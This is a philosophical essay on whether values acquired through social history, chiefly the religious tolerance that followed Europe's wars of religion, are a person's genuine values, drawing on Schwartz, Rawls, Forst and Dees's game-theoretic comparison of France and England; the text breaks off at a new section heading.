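# Values Acquired Through Social Interaction: Are They a Person's Genuine Values?

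## What it means to call a value acquired, and to call it genuine

Ruth, a hypothetical Protestant, lives next door to a Catholic family. She thinks their church teaches serious errors and would be sorry to see her children join it, but she would stand up to anyone who tried to close it. Two generations ago, the Protestants and Catholics in her town fought over religion until they were worn out. Few changed their minds about doctrine, but they agreed to leave each other alone, and their children grew up under that agreement. Ruth has never known anything else, and she believes people should be free to worship as they see fit.

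Ruth's tolerance is an acquired value, meaning one that a person holds because of experience, upbringing or dealings with others. If one side had won the fighting, she would probably not have it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a history counts against a value. Perhaps something that began as other people's truce can never be Ruth's own in the way her love for her children is, or perhaps its source is irrelevant. The usual historical example is the religious tolerance that developed in Europe after the wars of religion, but the same doubt can arise about any value that people pick up from one another. The question belongs to ethics and to metaethics, which is the study of what values are and what authority they have.

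### Values, desires, preferences and norms

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defined values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in a person's life. By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not. Thirst comes and goes with the state of the body, and people don't use it to judge laws or friends.

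People also rank their values, and the ranking matters because most acts serve one value but work against another. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition and conformity but mean giving up some pleasure and independence. Ruth gives something up by being tolerant too, perhaps the good opinion of the stricter members of her congregation. Her willingness to give that up is part of what makes her tolerance a value and not just a friendly feeling about her neighbors.

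A value is a lasting commitment to something a person considers worth wanting, which the person uses to guide and judge choices across many situations. Tolerance is one such value. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) lists it as one component of universalism, defined as concern with the welfare of all people and of nature. A person can have such a value without ever talking about it. Schwartz (2022) notes that in everyday decisions people rarely become aware of their values until two of them conflict.

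A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a person's subjective comparison of one item with another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without mentioning anything in the mind. Most economists did not follow him that far, but it is still tempting to think that people really value whatever they choose.

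Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, a paper about AI systems that would have to learn human values, gives several reasons to doubt that choices alone show what a person values. In one experiment, three-year-olds chose between pointing at a tray with two treats and a tray with five, knowing that they would receive the other tray. They frequently pointed at the five. Judged by their choices, they preferred fewer treats, which is surely wrong. A record of choices also leaves out the reasons for them, which matter when circumstances change. American landowners once had unlimited legal ownership of the air above their fields, but when aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court had to decide how much of that ownership was worth keeping. Ruth would face a similar problem if a religion her grandparents had never met opened a temple on her street. Her past conduct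 towards Catholics does not settle what she should do, but her reasons for it might.

Social norms are harder to tell apart from values, because the two can produce identical behaviour. Norms are a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do, and social pressure keeps them in place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, described in the same encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011), people want to follow a norm on the condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but isn't a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever others did.

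Bicchieri's account suggests a test for Ruth. Suppose the other Protestants in town began to harass Catholics and expected her to join in. Her tolerance is a value if she would still defend the church, but she has been following a norm if she would stop being tolerant when they did. Internalization, the process by which an outside demand becomes something a person does for their own reasons, can turn a norm into a value, but it shouldn't be assumed to have done so. Warner and DeFleur's 1969 research, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that discriminatory behaviour depended more on what people believed society expected of them than on what they personally thought right.

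### Where a value comes from, and whether anyone holds it

An innate value is a value, or a readiness to form it, that develops in people without teaching. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) reports that people call traits innate when they are typical of a species, hard to alter or have an evolutionary function, but a trait can have one of these properties without the others. Practically everyone believes that water quenches thirst, yet it would be odd to call that belief innate. Likewise, a value could appear in every society because every society teaches it. The word "innate" also carries a hint of praise. In experiments by Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels, people were less likely to call a behaviour innate if it was morally unacceptable. This is a reason to be a little wary of the feeling that innate values must be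 better than acquired ones.

A deeper difficulty is that every trait needs both genes and an environment. As the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out, it makes no sense to ask how many feet of a man's height came from his genes. Biologists can sensibly ask what explains the differences between people in a population, and the claim about Ruth is best read as a claim about such differences. Her capacity for sympathy and her dread of violence may well be inborn, but history explains why she differs from an ancestor who would have had Catholics fined. Schwartz traces differences in values to inborn needs and temperament as well as to social experience. He thinks the inborn part limits what a society can pass on, so parents and teachers have to tolerate some love of pleasure and excitement, however disruptive they find it.

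Values can change between generations as well as within one person, and the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, counts both as *value change*. Ruth's grandparents, for example, may have stayed intolerant all their lives. Tolerance does not pass down automatically, though. In Northern Ireland in 2024, 76% of adults told the research centre ARK (2025) that they would prefer a neighbourhood of mixed religion. The figure was 87% among those aged 65 and over, who were adults for much of the conflict known as the Troubles, and 63% among those aged 18 to 24. In ARK's Young Life and Times survey the following year, it was 43%. Comparing age groups at one point in time cannot separate the effect of remembering the violence from the effect of being older.

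None of this settles whether a person holds the value in the first place. A stated value is one a person professes, whether or not it guides what they do. A revealed value is one an observer infers from conduct. An acquired value can be held or merely stated. Suppose Ruth's cousin Mark praises religious freedom at public meetings because the town expects it, but votes every time against a building permit for the Catholic school. His professed tolerance has the same origin as Ruth's, but she holds the value and he only states it. Innate values can be merely stated too. A readiness to care for one's children presumably develops without teaching, but a father can profess devotion to a child he neglects.

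Conduct is no infallible guide either. When ARK asked adults in Northern Ireland in 2025 what kind of school they would want for their children, 64% preferred one of mixed religion. Only 8% of children attend the region's integrated schools, according to The Irish Times' *End of segregation in Northern Ireland is a long way off* (2025). The newspaper puts some of the gap down to hypocrisy among parents, but also to geography, segregated communities, a shortage of places and slow school authorities. Pivotal, the think tank behind the figure, found evidence that segregation in housing and segregation in schooling reinforce each other. A mother in an all-Catholic district with no integrated school in reach reveals very little by choosing the Catholic one. (The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, since a school can have pupils of both religions without being formally integrated.)

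People's conduct can also make their values look better than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1934 report by the sociologist Richard LaPiere that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, although the behaviour he witnessed towards Chinese people was tolerant. What people say needs as much interpretation as what they do. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may care about openness, but Schwartz remarks that they may instead belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. To work out which values a person holds, an observer has to know what options they had and what reasons they acted on.

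### Three questions in the word "genuine"

Someone who doubts that Ruth's tolerance is genuine may doubt that she really has it. Or they may grant that she has it but doubt that it is her own, rather than something the town put into her. Or they may doubt that other people, or Ruth herself in later life, should take it into account when deciding what to do. We can call a value "held" if the person really has it, "own" if it is hers, and "authoritative" if it should be taken into account in such decisions.

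The answers can differ for the same person. Imagine a woman who grew up in a closed sect whose elders punished every question. At thirty she puts obedience to them above everything else. She certainly holds the value, because it guides her across situations and she has given up a career and most of her friends for it, but that doesn't settle whether the value is her own. Now imagine a man who has despised a neighbouring faith since his youth, reads its defenders for years, and still affirms his contempt wholeheartedly. He holds that value and, on many accounts, it is his own, but the town council has no reason to give it weight when it decides who may build a temple.

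A value can also deserve weight even when it is unclear whether it is the person's own. If a father taught his son honesty by beating him, we may wonder how far the grown man's honesty is his own, and still think that he does well to stay honest and that his colleagues should respect his refusal to lie.

It matters which question an argument addresses. Ruth would very likely have been intolerant if she had been born in 1600. That fact has no bearing on whether she values tolerance now, but it might bear on whether the value is her own, and some philosophers think it bears on the authority of that value.

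### What it takes to become tolerant

Toleration is the practice of not suppressing what one thinks wrong, and tolerance is the attitude or value behind it. Rainer Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, divides the concept into three components. The first is objection, since a person can tolerate only what they think wrong or bad. If Ruth's daughter loses all interest in religion, she will live peaceably beside Catholics out of indifference, not tolerance. The second is acceptance, which requires reasons that outweigh the objection without removing it. The third is rejection, the point at which the reasons against a practice become too strong for a person to tolerate it. Ruth, for example, would not tolerate a church that kept its members by force.

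Forst adds that toleration must be voluntary. People who put up with something only because they can't stop it are enduring it, and perhaps Ruth's grandparents were only enduring it in the first months after the fighting. A weak minority can still be tolerant, as long as it would not suppress others if it could. Tolerance is also not always the right thing to ask for. If a racist who holds back from acting on his hatred counted as tolerant, he would be more tolerant the more he hated. Forst concludes that he needs to give up his racist beliefs, not tolerate the people he hates.

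Forst thinks toleration is good only when independent reasons support it. People can accept what they object to for different reasons, and he distinguishes four conceptions of toleration. One is the permission conception, under which an authority or majority lets a minority live by its beliefs as long as the minority accepts its inferior place. His example is the Edict of Nantes of 1598, the French crown's settlement with its Protestant subjects. Goethe had this arrangement in mind when he wrote that to tolerate is to insult.

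The coexistence conception applies to groups of roughly equal strength that leave each other alone because conflict would be worse for them, as in the Peace of Augsburg of 1555. Political philosophers call this a modus vivendi, a peace that each side keeps only because doing so serves its interests for now. If the balance of power shifts, the stronger side may no longer see a reason to be tolerant.

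On the respect conception, citizens who disagree deeply about how to live regard each other as moral and political equals, and want common rules that all of them can accept. Some who hold this view would confine religious differences to private life, as the French authorities did when they kept headscarves out of state schools. Others would allow those differences in public, if necessary through exceptions to general laws. On the esteem conception, which is even more demanding, the tolerant person finds something of real ethical worth in the other religion, while still thinking it partly mistaken and less attractive than their own.

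Forst does not present these conceptions as stages, and all of them can exist in one society at once. But they clarify what it means to say that a person or a people "became tolerant". Ruth's grandparents went from war to coexistence without acquiring a new value, because they only had to revise their estimate of how much fighting would harm them. Ruth has arrived at respect, so she has a reason to leave the Catholics free even when doing so no longer benefits her. The dispute is about whether this reason is genuinely hers.

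Without the distinction, we can mistake one kind of tolerance for a failure to hold another. *Religion in India* (Sahgal, Evans and colleagues, 2021), a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 30,000 adults, found wide agreement across India's religions that respecting other faiths is a very important part of one's own. Yet 36% of Hindus would not accept a Muslim as a neighbour, and about two-thirds thought it very important to stop Hindus from marrying outside their religion. Hindus who thought it very important to stop Hindu women from marrying out were nearly as likely to put great importance on respecting other religions (82%) as those who were not concerned about such marriages at all (85%). Many respondents probably hold a value closer to coexistence than to what Forst means by respect or esteem, rather than stating a value they do not hold. A survey question about importance cannot show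 whether they would keep to that value if it stopped suiting their own community.

There are five positions on whether a value like Ruth's is genuine. The first is that the values people are born with are the basic ones, and that what Ruth learned from her town's history is genuine only insofar as it derives from them. The second is that a value is a person's own if they now approve of having it on reflection, wherever it came from. The third is that a value is a person's own only if it formed in the right way, for instance without indoctrination. The fourth is that all human values arise in social life, so no one has a set of values untouched by it that could be more genuine than the acquired ones. The fifth is that a value is genuine if there is good reason for it, regardless of who first held it and why.

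## How religious tolerance grew out of the wars of religion

After the Reformation split western Christianity in the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants fought each other, on and off, for more than a hundred years. The French Wars of Religion lasted from about 1560 to 1598. In England the worst quarrel was between two kinds of Protestant, the Anglicans of the established church and the Puritans, and it contributed to the civil war of the 1640s. Few people on any side thought that a country could stay at peace with more than one religion, or that it should try. Yet many of their descendants came to regard religious freedom as good in itself.

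The best-known explanation comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) used toleration after the Reformation as his model because he wanted to show that citizens who disagree about religion can share something firmer than a truce. He described how such a change could happen but did not reconstruct it from archives. Beiner, in *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism*, points out that Rawls offered even his later, fuller version of the history as a conjecture.

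Rawls thought these wars were unusually hard to settle because both sides had the same kind of religion. As Beiner recounts, he described both medieval Catholicism and its Protestant rivals as religions that promised salvation, demanded belief in a creed and set out to convert everyone. People who think a neighbour's salvation is at stake can't compromise over it as they might over a tax. They could even see force as kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Augustine, who had once defended freedom of conscience, concluded during a schism in the church that love could require coercion if nothing else would save the person.

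### Rawls's three stages

Rawls begins with a truce in which Catholics and Protestants reluctantly accept toleration because the only alternative is endless civil war. This is the modus vivendi that Ruth's grandparents agreed to, and Rawls compares it to a treaty between two hostile states.

In the 1987 article, Rawls goes straight from the truce to a moral agreement. *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005), the expanded edition of a 1993 book, adds a stage between them, the "constitutional consensus". *Establishing Toleration* (Dees, 1999) summarises this as the stage at which people accept liberal principles only as their society's way of making political decisions. By then, both sides in Ruth's town might take a dispute about church bells to the council and accept its ruling because that is how the town settles disputes. They need no view on why both religions deserve an equal say.

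The last stage is an overlapping consensus, in which each group affirms the same political principles for its own moral reasons rather than as part of a bargain. Rawls illustrates this with three outlooks. A religious believer supports freedom of worship because her faith teaches that belief must be free. A follower of Kant or John Stuart Mill supports it because he values autonomy or individuality in every part of life. A third person has no philosophical system but thinks that the values of fair cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

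It is hard to see how a truce could have led people to believe in tolerance. In the sixteenth century, Catholic and Protestant churches both taught that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy. If people derived their politics from their theology, they would have had to change their theology before they could accept tolerance, and a truce gave them no theological reason to do so.

Rawls replies that most people don't derive their politics that way. A political principle may follow from a person's religion, be compatible with it, or contradict it, and few people ask which. He calls this a "looseness" in their views, and it allows them to commit to a principle before working out how it fits their religion. People see what religious peace does for their town and grow attached to the rules that secure it. If they later notice that the rules conflict with their doctrine, they may well revise the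 doctrine rather than the rules.

Rawls suggests that people find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to believe in the damnation of those with whom they have long cooperated on fair terms. For example, a Catholic baker who has sold bread to Protestants for twenty years, and who once lent money to one of them and was repaid, might hear a visiting preacher say that the king should drive them all out. The baker may decide that the preacher has misunderstood Christian charity, even if he cannot say where the sermon went wrong.

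Whole churches can revise their doctrines too, but they may take centuries. In a note that Beiner quotes, Rawls says that the Catholic Church did not radically change its attitude to persecution until the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s. Rawls also discusses the legal scholar Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, who argues that Muslims should interpret Islamic law through Muhammad's earlier teachings in Mecca rather than his later ones in Medina. On this reading, Islamic law supports complete freedom of choice in religion. A believer who accepts this reading has a religious reason for toleration, even if experience of constitutional government first led them to look for one.

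Rawls also has to explain why people would become attached to the rules. Part of his answer is that a liberal constitution fixes basic rights permanently, so no group has to fear losing them when its rivals gain strength. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, also makes the psychological assumption that people will do their part in arrangements they believe to be fair, as long as they have enough assurance that others will do theirs. People come to trust others whom they see deliberately keeping to the rules, and this trust deepens the longer the cooperation succeeds.

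Some of the change is ordinary learning. Rawls notes that before anyone had made toleration work, nobody could know that a religiously divided society could be stable and reasonably harmonious, and centuries of intolerance seemed to confirm that it couldn't. A person who stops believing this has corrected a mistake about how societies work. They may still not want the other religion to flourish, but they have lost one of the main reasons for suppressing it.

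### Would a group stay tolerant if it became dominant?

A truce and a moral agreement can look the same for decades, since in both cases people leave each other's churches alone. Rawls tells them apart by asking what a group would do if it became dominant. If it would still support toleration, it supports toleration for its own sake. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants fail this test, because each church would have used the power of the state against the other as soon as it could.

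In a 1997 essay included in the expanded *Political Liberalism*, Rawls describes another failure of tolerance. Some citizens support religious liberty only while their own religion keeps its numbers and influence. They would resist the law if their religion began to decline, even if they remained completely free to practise it. So we should also ask how a group would behave if it were shrinking. Rawls requires everyone to give up for good the hope of changing the constitution to make their religion supreme.

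The test needs refining, since a dominant group might leave a minority alone only because suppressing it would take too many resources. Baiasu (2016), in *Toleration and Pragmatism*, reports an example from the political theorist Glen Newey. During the Second World War, the Nazis could have diverted even more resources from the fighting to hunt down Jews. They showed no tolerance by not doing so, because only the growing drain on the war effort stopped them. The test should therefore ask whether a group would hold back even if it had the power to persecute and could do so easily.

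There is rarely direct historical evidence on that question, and people may be wrong about what they would do. But the balance of power does sometimes shift, as it did decisively in seventeenth-century France, and an observer can then learn a good deal about why a truce had held.

### The Edict of Nantes and the Toleration Act

The philosopher Richard Dees thinks Rawls makes the move from truce to conviction look too easy. He compares France and England, which both ended religious wars with a law on toleration. The truce broke down within a generation in France but lasted in England, where people gradually extended it.

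Henri IV issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598. He had led the Huguenots, the French Protestants, until he became a Catholic in 1593. Under the edict, Huguenots could worship in most places where they were already established, and they managed many of their own affairs in the regions they controlled. Special courts heard their disputes with Catholics. Secret articles also let them keep armed garrisons in important towns at the Crown's expense.

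Dees argues that the two sides never came to trust each other. They trusted Henri, more or less, to punish whoever broke the peace first. A Catholic fanatic assassinated him in 1610, and his widow, Marie de Médici, a devout Catholic, ruled on behalf of their young son, Louis XIII. Many Huguenots soon joined a revolt of the nobility. In 1620 Louis XIII marched an army into the largely Protestant territory of Béarn, and the Huguenots rebelled. They lost the war and, by 1629, their garrisons. In the 1670s Louis XIV began a campaign to force the Huguenots to convert. After 1681 he quartered soldiers in Protestant homes, with orders to make life unbearable until the family converted. He revoked the edict in 1685 and outlawed Protestantism.

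The English Toleration Act of 1689 was in some ways much less generous. It granted freedom of worship only to Protestants who believed in the Trinity, which excluded Catholics, Unitarians and non-Christians. Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England, got no fortresses or courts of their own, and only Anglicans could hold public office. But the authorities seldom enforced the harsher rules, and some Dissenters qualified for office by attending Anglican services just often enough. Parliament relieved Catholics of some restrictions in 1791, opened offices to Dissenters in 1828 and emancipated Catholics in 1829. The public was often less tolerant than the law. Crowds attacked Catholics in 1780, and most people opposed emancipation in 1829. Still, Parliament never took back the freedom of worship it had granted in 1689.

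### Why better enforcement could not have made the French tolerant

Dees uses simple game theory to argue that a more reliable peacekeeper would not have been enough for France. In his model, each side can accept toleration as a good, keep a truce, or fight. That makes nine possible outcomes, which each side ranks from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). In the table below, the Catholics' ranking comes first in each cell and the Huguenots' second.

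**France in 1600**

| | Huguenots accept toleration as a good | Huguenots keep a truce | Huguenots fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catholics accept toleration as a good** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 6, 9 |
| **Catholics keep a truce** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 | 5, 8 |
| **Catholics fight** | 9, 5 | 8, 6 | 7, 7 |

Attacking a peaceful opponent ranks eighth or ninth, because both sides expected Henri to punish the aggressor. If the Huguenots keep the truce, the Catholics get their fourth-best outcome by embracing toleration, their second-best by keeping the truce, or their eighth-best by fighting, so they keep the truce. The Huguenots face the same choice if the Catholics keep it. The truce holds because neither side can do better by changing course alone.

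Both sides rank a mutual truce second, above mutual acceptance of toleration as a good, which they rank third. They prefer the truce because it allowed each side to keep hoping to win. Henri set up institutions for converting Huguenots peacefully, while many Huguenots saw the peace as a chance to recover until they could convert more of France. To accept toleration as a good, both sides would have had to give up that hope. Many believed that doing so would abandon their neighbours to damnation and put their own salvation at risk.

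For this reason Dees denies that the French were in a prisoners' dilemma, where both sides would be better off cooperating but each has an incentive not to. If they had been, both would have ranked mutual toleration second and the truce third, wanting the deeper peace but afraid to go first. Good institutions can often help with that problem without changing anyone's values, by giving each side reason to believe that the other will cooperate. But in the France of 1600, both sides would have turned down a binding agreement to become tolerant on the same day.

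Nobody can simply decide to value something, and Dees acknowledges that accepting toleration as a good is not an ordinary strategy. But he argues that people sometimes see an advantage in having a different attitude and then try to acquire it, as a shy person might by joining a debating club. Neither side in France saw such an advantage.

After Henri's death, the Huguenots came to believe that the government would no longer punish Catholics who attacked them. Dees uses a different set of rankings to represent the situation as the Huguenots saw it.

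**France in 1615, as the Huguenots saw it**

| | Huguenots accept toleration as a good | Huguenots keep a truce | Huguenots fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catholics accept toleration as a good** | 3, 4 | 6, 2 | 9, 7 |
| **Catholics keep a truce** | 2, 3 | 5, 1 | 8, 6 |
| **Catholics fight** | 1, 9 | 4, 8 | 7, 5 |

Fighting is now the Catholics' dominant strategy, meaning it is their best choice whatever the Huguenots do. Their best ranking in each column is in the bottom row. The Huguenots most prefer a mutual truce, but if they expect an attack, fighting gives them their fifth-best outcome and keeping the truce gives them their eighth, so they fight. Dees says it is hard to know whether the Huguenots were right about the Catholics, because their own preparations made the Catholics more suspicious.

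Both sides still preferred the truce to the war they ended up in, so a ruler both trusted might have saved the peace in 1615, as Henri IV had done before. Enforcement could keep people from fighting, but in 1600 it could not have made them value toleration, because neither side wanted to value it.

Dees inferred these rankings from what the two sides did and taught, and a historian might dispute several of them. His conclusion about 1600 depends mainly on one, the preference for a truce over mutual toleration, and the continuing efforts at conversion are good evidence for it. His assumption that each side had a single set of preferences is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a French group, the Politiques, who put the stability of the state above religious unity and recommended toleration where a country was already divided. They would presumably have ranked the outcomes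 differently.

### Conversion

If neither side had a reason to become tolerant, given what it already believed, then something other than reasoning had to contribute to the change. Dees calls such a change a conversion, his term for a change of values in which a crucial part is purely causal. That part comes from some outside influence and not from rational reflection on one's own beliefs and values.

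The change he has in mind is fairly modest. People on both sides already valued peaceful cooperation and only had to rank it well above religious supremacy. They could still hope that everyone would join their church, as long as they relied on persuasion alone.

Dees does not think arguments could have brought about even this much. John Locke argued in 1689 that nobody should be forced to profess a religion, and modern readers tend to agree. But his critic Jonas Proast replied that force can at least make people listen to arguments for the true faith. Others might add that suppressing a heresy may save the heretics' children, even if it does nothing for the parents. Dees rejects persecution, but he does not think these claims are irrational, or even false. Someone who believed them, and believed that salvation was at stake, could understand the argument for toleration and still not be persuaded.

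The chronology gives him some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sebastian Castellio argued in 1554 that true faith requires freedom of conscience, and in 1593 Jean Bodin wrote a dialogue in which people of different religions end up respecting each other without settling their disagreement. Serious arguments for toleration therefore existed before the Edict of Nantes, but they did not prevent its revocation. They may still have mattered later, since an argument that fails to persuade one generation can persuade a later one that has less to fear.

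Dees's definition of "conversion" is broad enough to include a man whose brain injury makes him indifferent to heresy, and it may also include the baker who lost his fear of Protestants by dealing with them. The baker had a good reason to lose his fear, since his customers paid their debts and left his church alone. Calling such a change a "conversion" means that reflection on existing beliefs would not have been enough to produce it. People who converted to tolerance could still have had good reasons for doing so.

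Rawls is closer to Dees on this point than he first appears. He also says that an overlapping consensus needs historical good fortune, and his remark about damnation describes how long cooperation changes people, not an argument that persuades them. They disagree mainly about what can start the process. Rawls thinks living under a successful truce can, while Dees thinks France shows that a truce does not by itself lead people to support it.

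The French case is an imperfect test of Rawls's theory, however. He assumes that the warring groups have accepted liberal principles, with equal basic rights for everyone, if only as a truce. But the Edict of Nantes reaffirmed the supremacy of Catholicism and gave the Huguenots a set of privileges. Dees could answer, probably correctly, that no one in 1598 would have agreed to anything more equal. But toleration grew in England, which did not begin with equal rights either.

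### What could not start the process

England differed from France in three ways that people often credit with producing tolerance. Its Dissenters had rights as individuals rather than as a separate community, its Parliament gave them some political voice, and its markets were freer. Dees concludes that these advantages help only after many people have become tolerant.

The argument about individual rights is that the Huguenots' semi-independent territory cut them off from Catholics, who went on demonising them, while English Dissenters lived among Anglicans and got to know them. Dees partly agrees. But black and white people lived close together in the American South for generations without much trust between them. Separate institutions can also keep the peace. In the Ottoman Empire, Christian and Jewish communities governed their own affairs for nearly five hundred years, but only if they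 accepted a subordinate place. In France, any arrangement that gave the Huguenots enough power to feel safe made the Catholics feel threatened. Individual rights would have left the Huguenots too exposed to pressure from the majority, and the Catholics did not want Protestants free to preach all over the country.

People can learn from representative government that they can disagree without going to war, but it can also give a hostile majority more power. During the Popish Plot scare of the 1670s, popular pressure made life worse for English Catholics. Dees thinks that if the Bourbon kings had allowed a strong parliament, the Catholic majority might well have used it to restrict the Huguenots further.

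The argument that markets encourage tolerance goes back at least to Voltaire, who admired the London Stock Exchange, where Jews, Muslims and Christians dealt with one another as if they shared a religion and called only bankrupts infidels. But a trader who depends on intolerant customers has a financial reason to be intolerant too. In the segregated South, a white restaurant owner who served black customers would have lost his white ones. Commercial success can also provoke resentment. Many Huguenots went into trade because they had little hope of advancement in the army or the judiciary, and their Catholic neighbours complained of unfair competition.

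These are good reasons to doubt that any of the three is enough to make people tolerant, but they don't rule out that one of them sometimes leads the first few people to become tolerant. Tolerance that is bad for business in one town may be good for business in another, where the best carpenter is a Quaker. Dees also notes that in parts of France where Catholics and Protestants were roughly equal in number, they often shared public offices and cemeteries, and their children intermarried without serious consequences. In those places, living together on equal terms may have done more to make people tolerant than his general conclusion allows.

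### Trust and a common enemy

Dees attributes the English success to unplanned circumstances. The English had watched toleration fail in France and succeed in the Netherlands. William III, who came to the throne in 1689, knew Dutch toleration at first hand and supported toleration in England, as did most of his successors. The upheavals of the 1650s had produced so many sects, from Quakers to Fifth Monarchists, that people were used to religious variety. The act of 1689 covered only Protestant groups, so Anglicans did not have to accept too much at once.

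Above all, these Protestants had a common enemy. Louis XIV was threatening his neighbours, and the Catholic supporters of the deposed James II wanted to put him back on the throne. Anglicans found that they needed the Dissenters, whom they still thought wrong about bishops and worship but now also saw as fellow Protestants and Englishmen. As the two groups worked together, they began to trust each other, and toleration no longer felt like a dangerous concession. Rawls and Dees both think trust and toleration strengthen each other over time, but Dees insists that at least a little trust has to come first.

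This explanation is uncomfortable because it means that Anglicans learned to tolerate Dissenters partly by fearing Catholics. Dees does not think this spoils the result forever. The alliance lasted long enough for many Anglicans to grow up thinking of Presbyterians as people with whom they shared important goals, and they could then come to see other groups the same way. He sees a similar development in the United States, where many people who once insisted that their country rested on Protestant values later spoke of Christian values, and then of Judeo-Christian ones. The shared cause need not be hostility to anyone, and he hopes that a common history or liberty could serve as well.

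With only two countries and at least five differences between them, we cannot tell how much each difference mattered. Perhaps a supportive king and many sects would have been enough without Louis XIV. The comparison better supports the more limited claim that a truce can last for decades without becoming a shared value, and that whether it becomes one depends partly on luck.

### Coexistence before the theory

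Rawls and Dees both begin with a treaty or statute made by those in power and ask how people then came to believe in toleration. Many historians now think this gives too much importance to laws and philosophers. Benjamin Kaplan, in *Divided by Faith* (2007), argued that toleration in early modern Europe was primarily a practice that ordinary people worked out locally, often without any principle to justify it. In Dutch cities, for example, Catholics worshipped in churches hidden behind the fronts of ordinary houses. Their neighbours knew, but as long as the building did not look like a church, everyone could carry on as if the town had one religion.

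The mixed French towns fit this picture. Families there shared graveyards and married across the religious divide in a century when the Crown was working to end toleration and few theologians defended it. If practice often came before theory, Rawls's idea of looseness becomes more plausible, since these people evidently acted without their churches' approval.

But people can get along with particular neighbours without being tolerant. Alexandra Walsham, in *Charitable Hatred* (2006), showed how closely tolerance and intolerance were entangled in England between 1500 and 1700. People could regard punishing religious error as charity and still live peaceably beside someone they thought was in error. A village might protect a Catholic family for years, then turn on it during a scare. By Rawls's test, many of these villagers did not value toleration. They liked the people next door or disliked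 trouble, though a value can grow from such motives.

### Is a truce good enough?

Rawls treats the truce as something to outgrow, but other political philosophers think he undervalues it. John Gray, in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), argued that liberals have pursued two aims under the name of toleration. Some hope that people will eventually agree on the best way to live, while others only want people with different ways of life to live together in peace. Gray defended the second aim. He thought people can flourish in many incompatible ways, so they should look for terms of coexistence rather than hope for agreement on principles.

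For Rawls, a modus vivendi rests on self-interest and a balance of power. John Horton, a British political theorist, defends a broader version. Baiasu explains that it can draw on anything that helps people reach a settlement, including their moral beliefs. One person may keep the peace because she hates bloodshed, and another because he gave his word. They may regard the settlement as second-best and still accept it as legitimate. Horton requires only that it not be seriously unjust.

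The political theorist Peter Jones, whose criticisms Baiasu also reports, doubts that Horton's account describes stable democracies very well, because their citizens seem to agree on basic principles more deeply than it requires. He also notes that people may eventually stop feeling any disagreement with an arrangement that began as a compromise. Newey sees a conflict between toleration and a truce. On the usual view, people tolerate something only if they could suppress it, but the parties to a truce put up with each other because neither can win. Forst's allowance, mentioned earlier, for a weak minority that would not suppress others if it could removes some of this difficulty, but it does not apply to the sixteenth-century churches, which would have suppressed their rivals if they could.

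Gray and Horton have a good case against treating a truce as a moral failure. A truce that stops a massacre is valuable, whatever people's motives for keeping it. But their defence is about whether a settlement is worth having, and it can be even if nobody involved values tolerance. Horton's broader description is also a useful reminder that someone who keeps a truce may already be acting on a value, such as peace or honesty, and that value may be entirely their own.

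### Three people to compare

Ruth inherited her tolerance, but other people in this history came to their peaceful conduct in other ways. Three imaginary people will serve as examples.

Étienne is a Catholic cloth merchant in France in 1600. He believes that the Huguenots are leading souls to hell and that a good king would stop them. He leaves them alone because he fears the Crown would punish him if he didn't. He values peace because he lost a brother in the wars, but he does not value tolerance. If the king stopped punishing people for burning down the Huguenot meeting house, Étienne would help burn it down.

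In 1689 Thomas, an Anglican shipowner in Bristol, thinks the Toleration Act is a mistake and that Dissenters are rebels who would behead another king given the chance. The war with France then forces him into partnership with a Presbyterian named Samuel. They lose a ship together, and Samuel pays his share of the debt when he could have run from it. Ten years later Thomas speaks against a proposal to close Samuel's chapel, which hurts his standing somewhat in his own parish. No sermon or book changed his mind, and he would find it hard to explain what did. He still wants Catholics kept out of public life.

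Hannah, Thomas's granddaughter, grew up eating at Samuel's table, and her parents taught her that decent people don't interfere with other people's worship. She thinks the Presbyterians are mistaken about bishops, but she would defend their chapel even if every Anglican in Bristol turned against it. Unlike her grandfather, she can't remember ever thinking otherwise.

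## The view that the values people are born with are the basic ones

Thomas did not have to be taught to resent a cheat or to like a partner who paid his debts. People everywhere seem to develop such reactions, whatever their parents teach them. Nativism about values here means the view that these inborn motives are the basic ones and that acquired values are the forms they take in a particular place. A nativist would count Thomas's tolerance as genuine if it developed from something like his inborn regard for reliable partners, and otherwise as only a habit he had picked up in Bristol.

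A trait is "inborn" here if it develops reliably across the range of surroundings normal for the species, even if it appears years after birth, as sexual desire does. This is how the evolutionary psychologists Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) define "innate" in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*. Evolutionary psychologists try to explain how the mind works by asking what natural selection shaped it to do.

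### Why experience cannot supply every value

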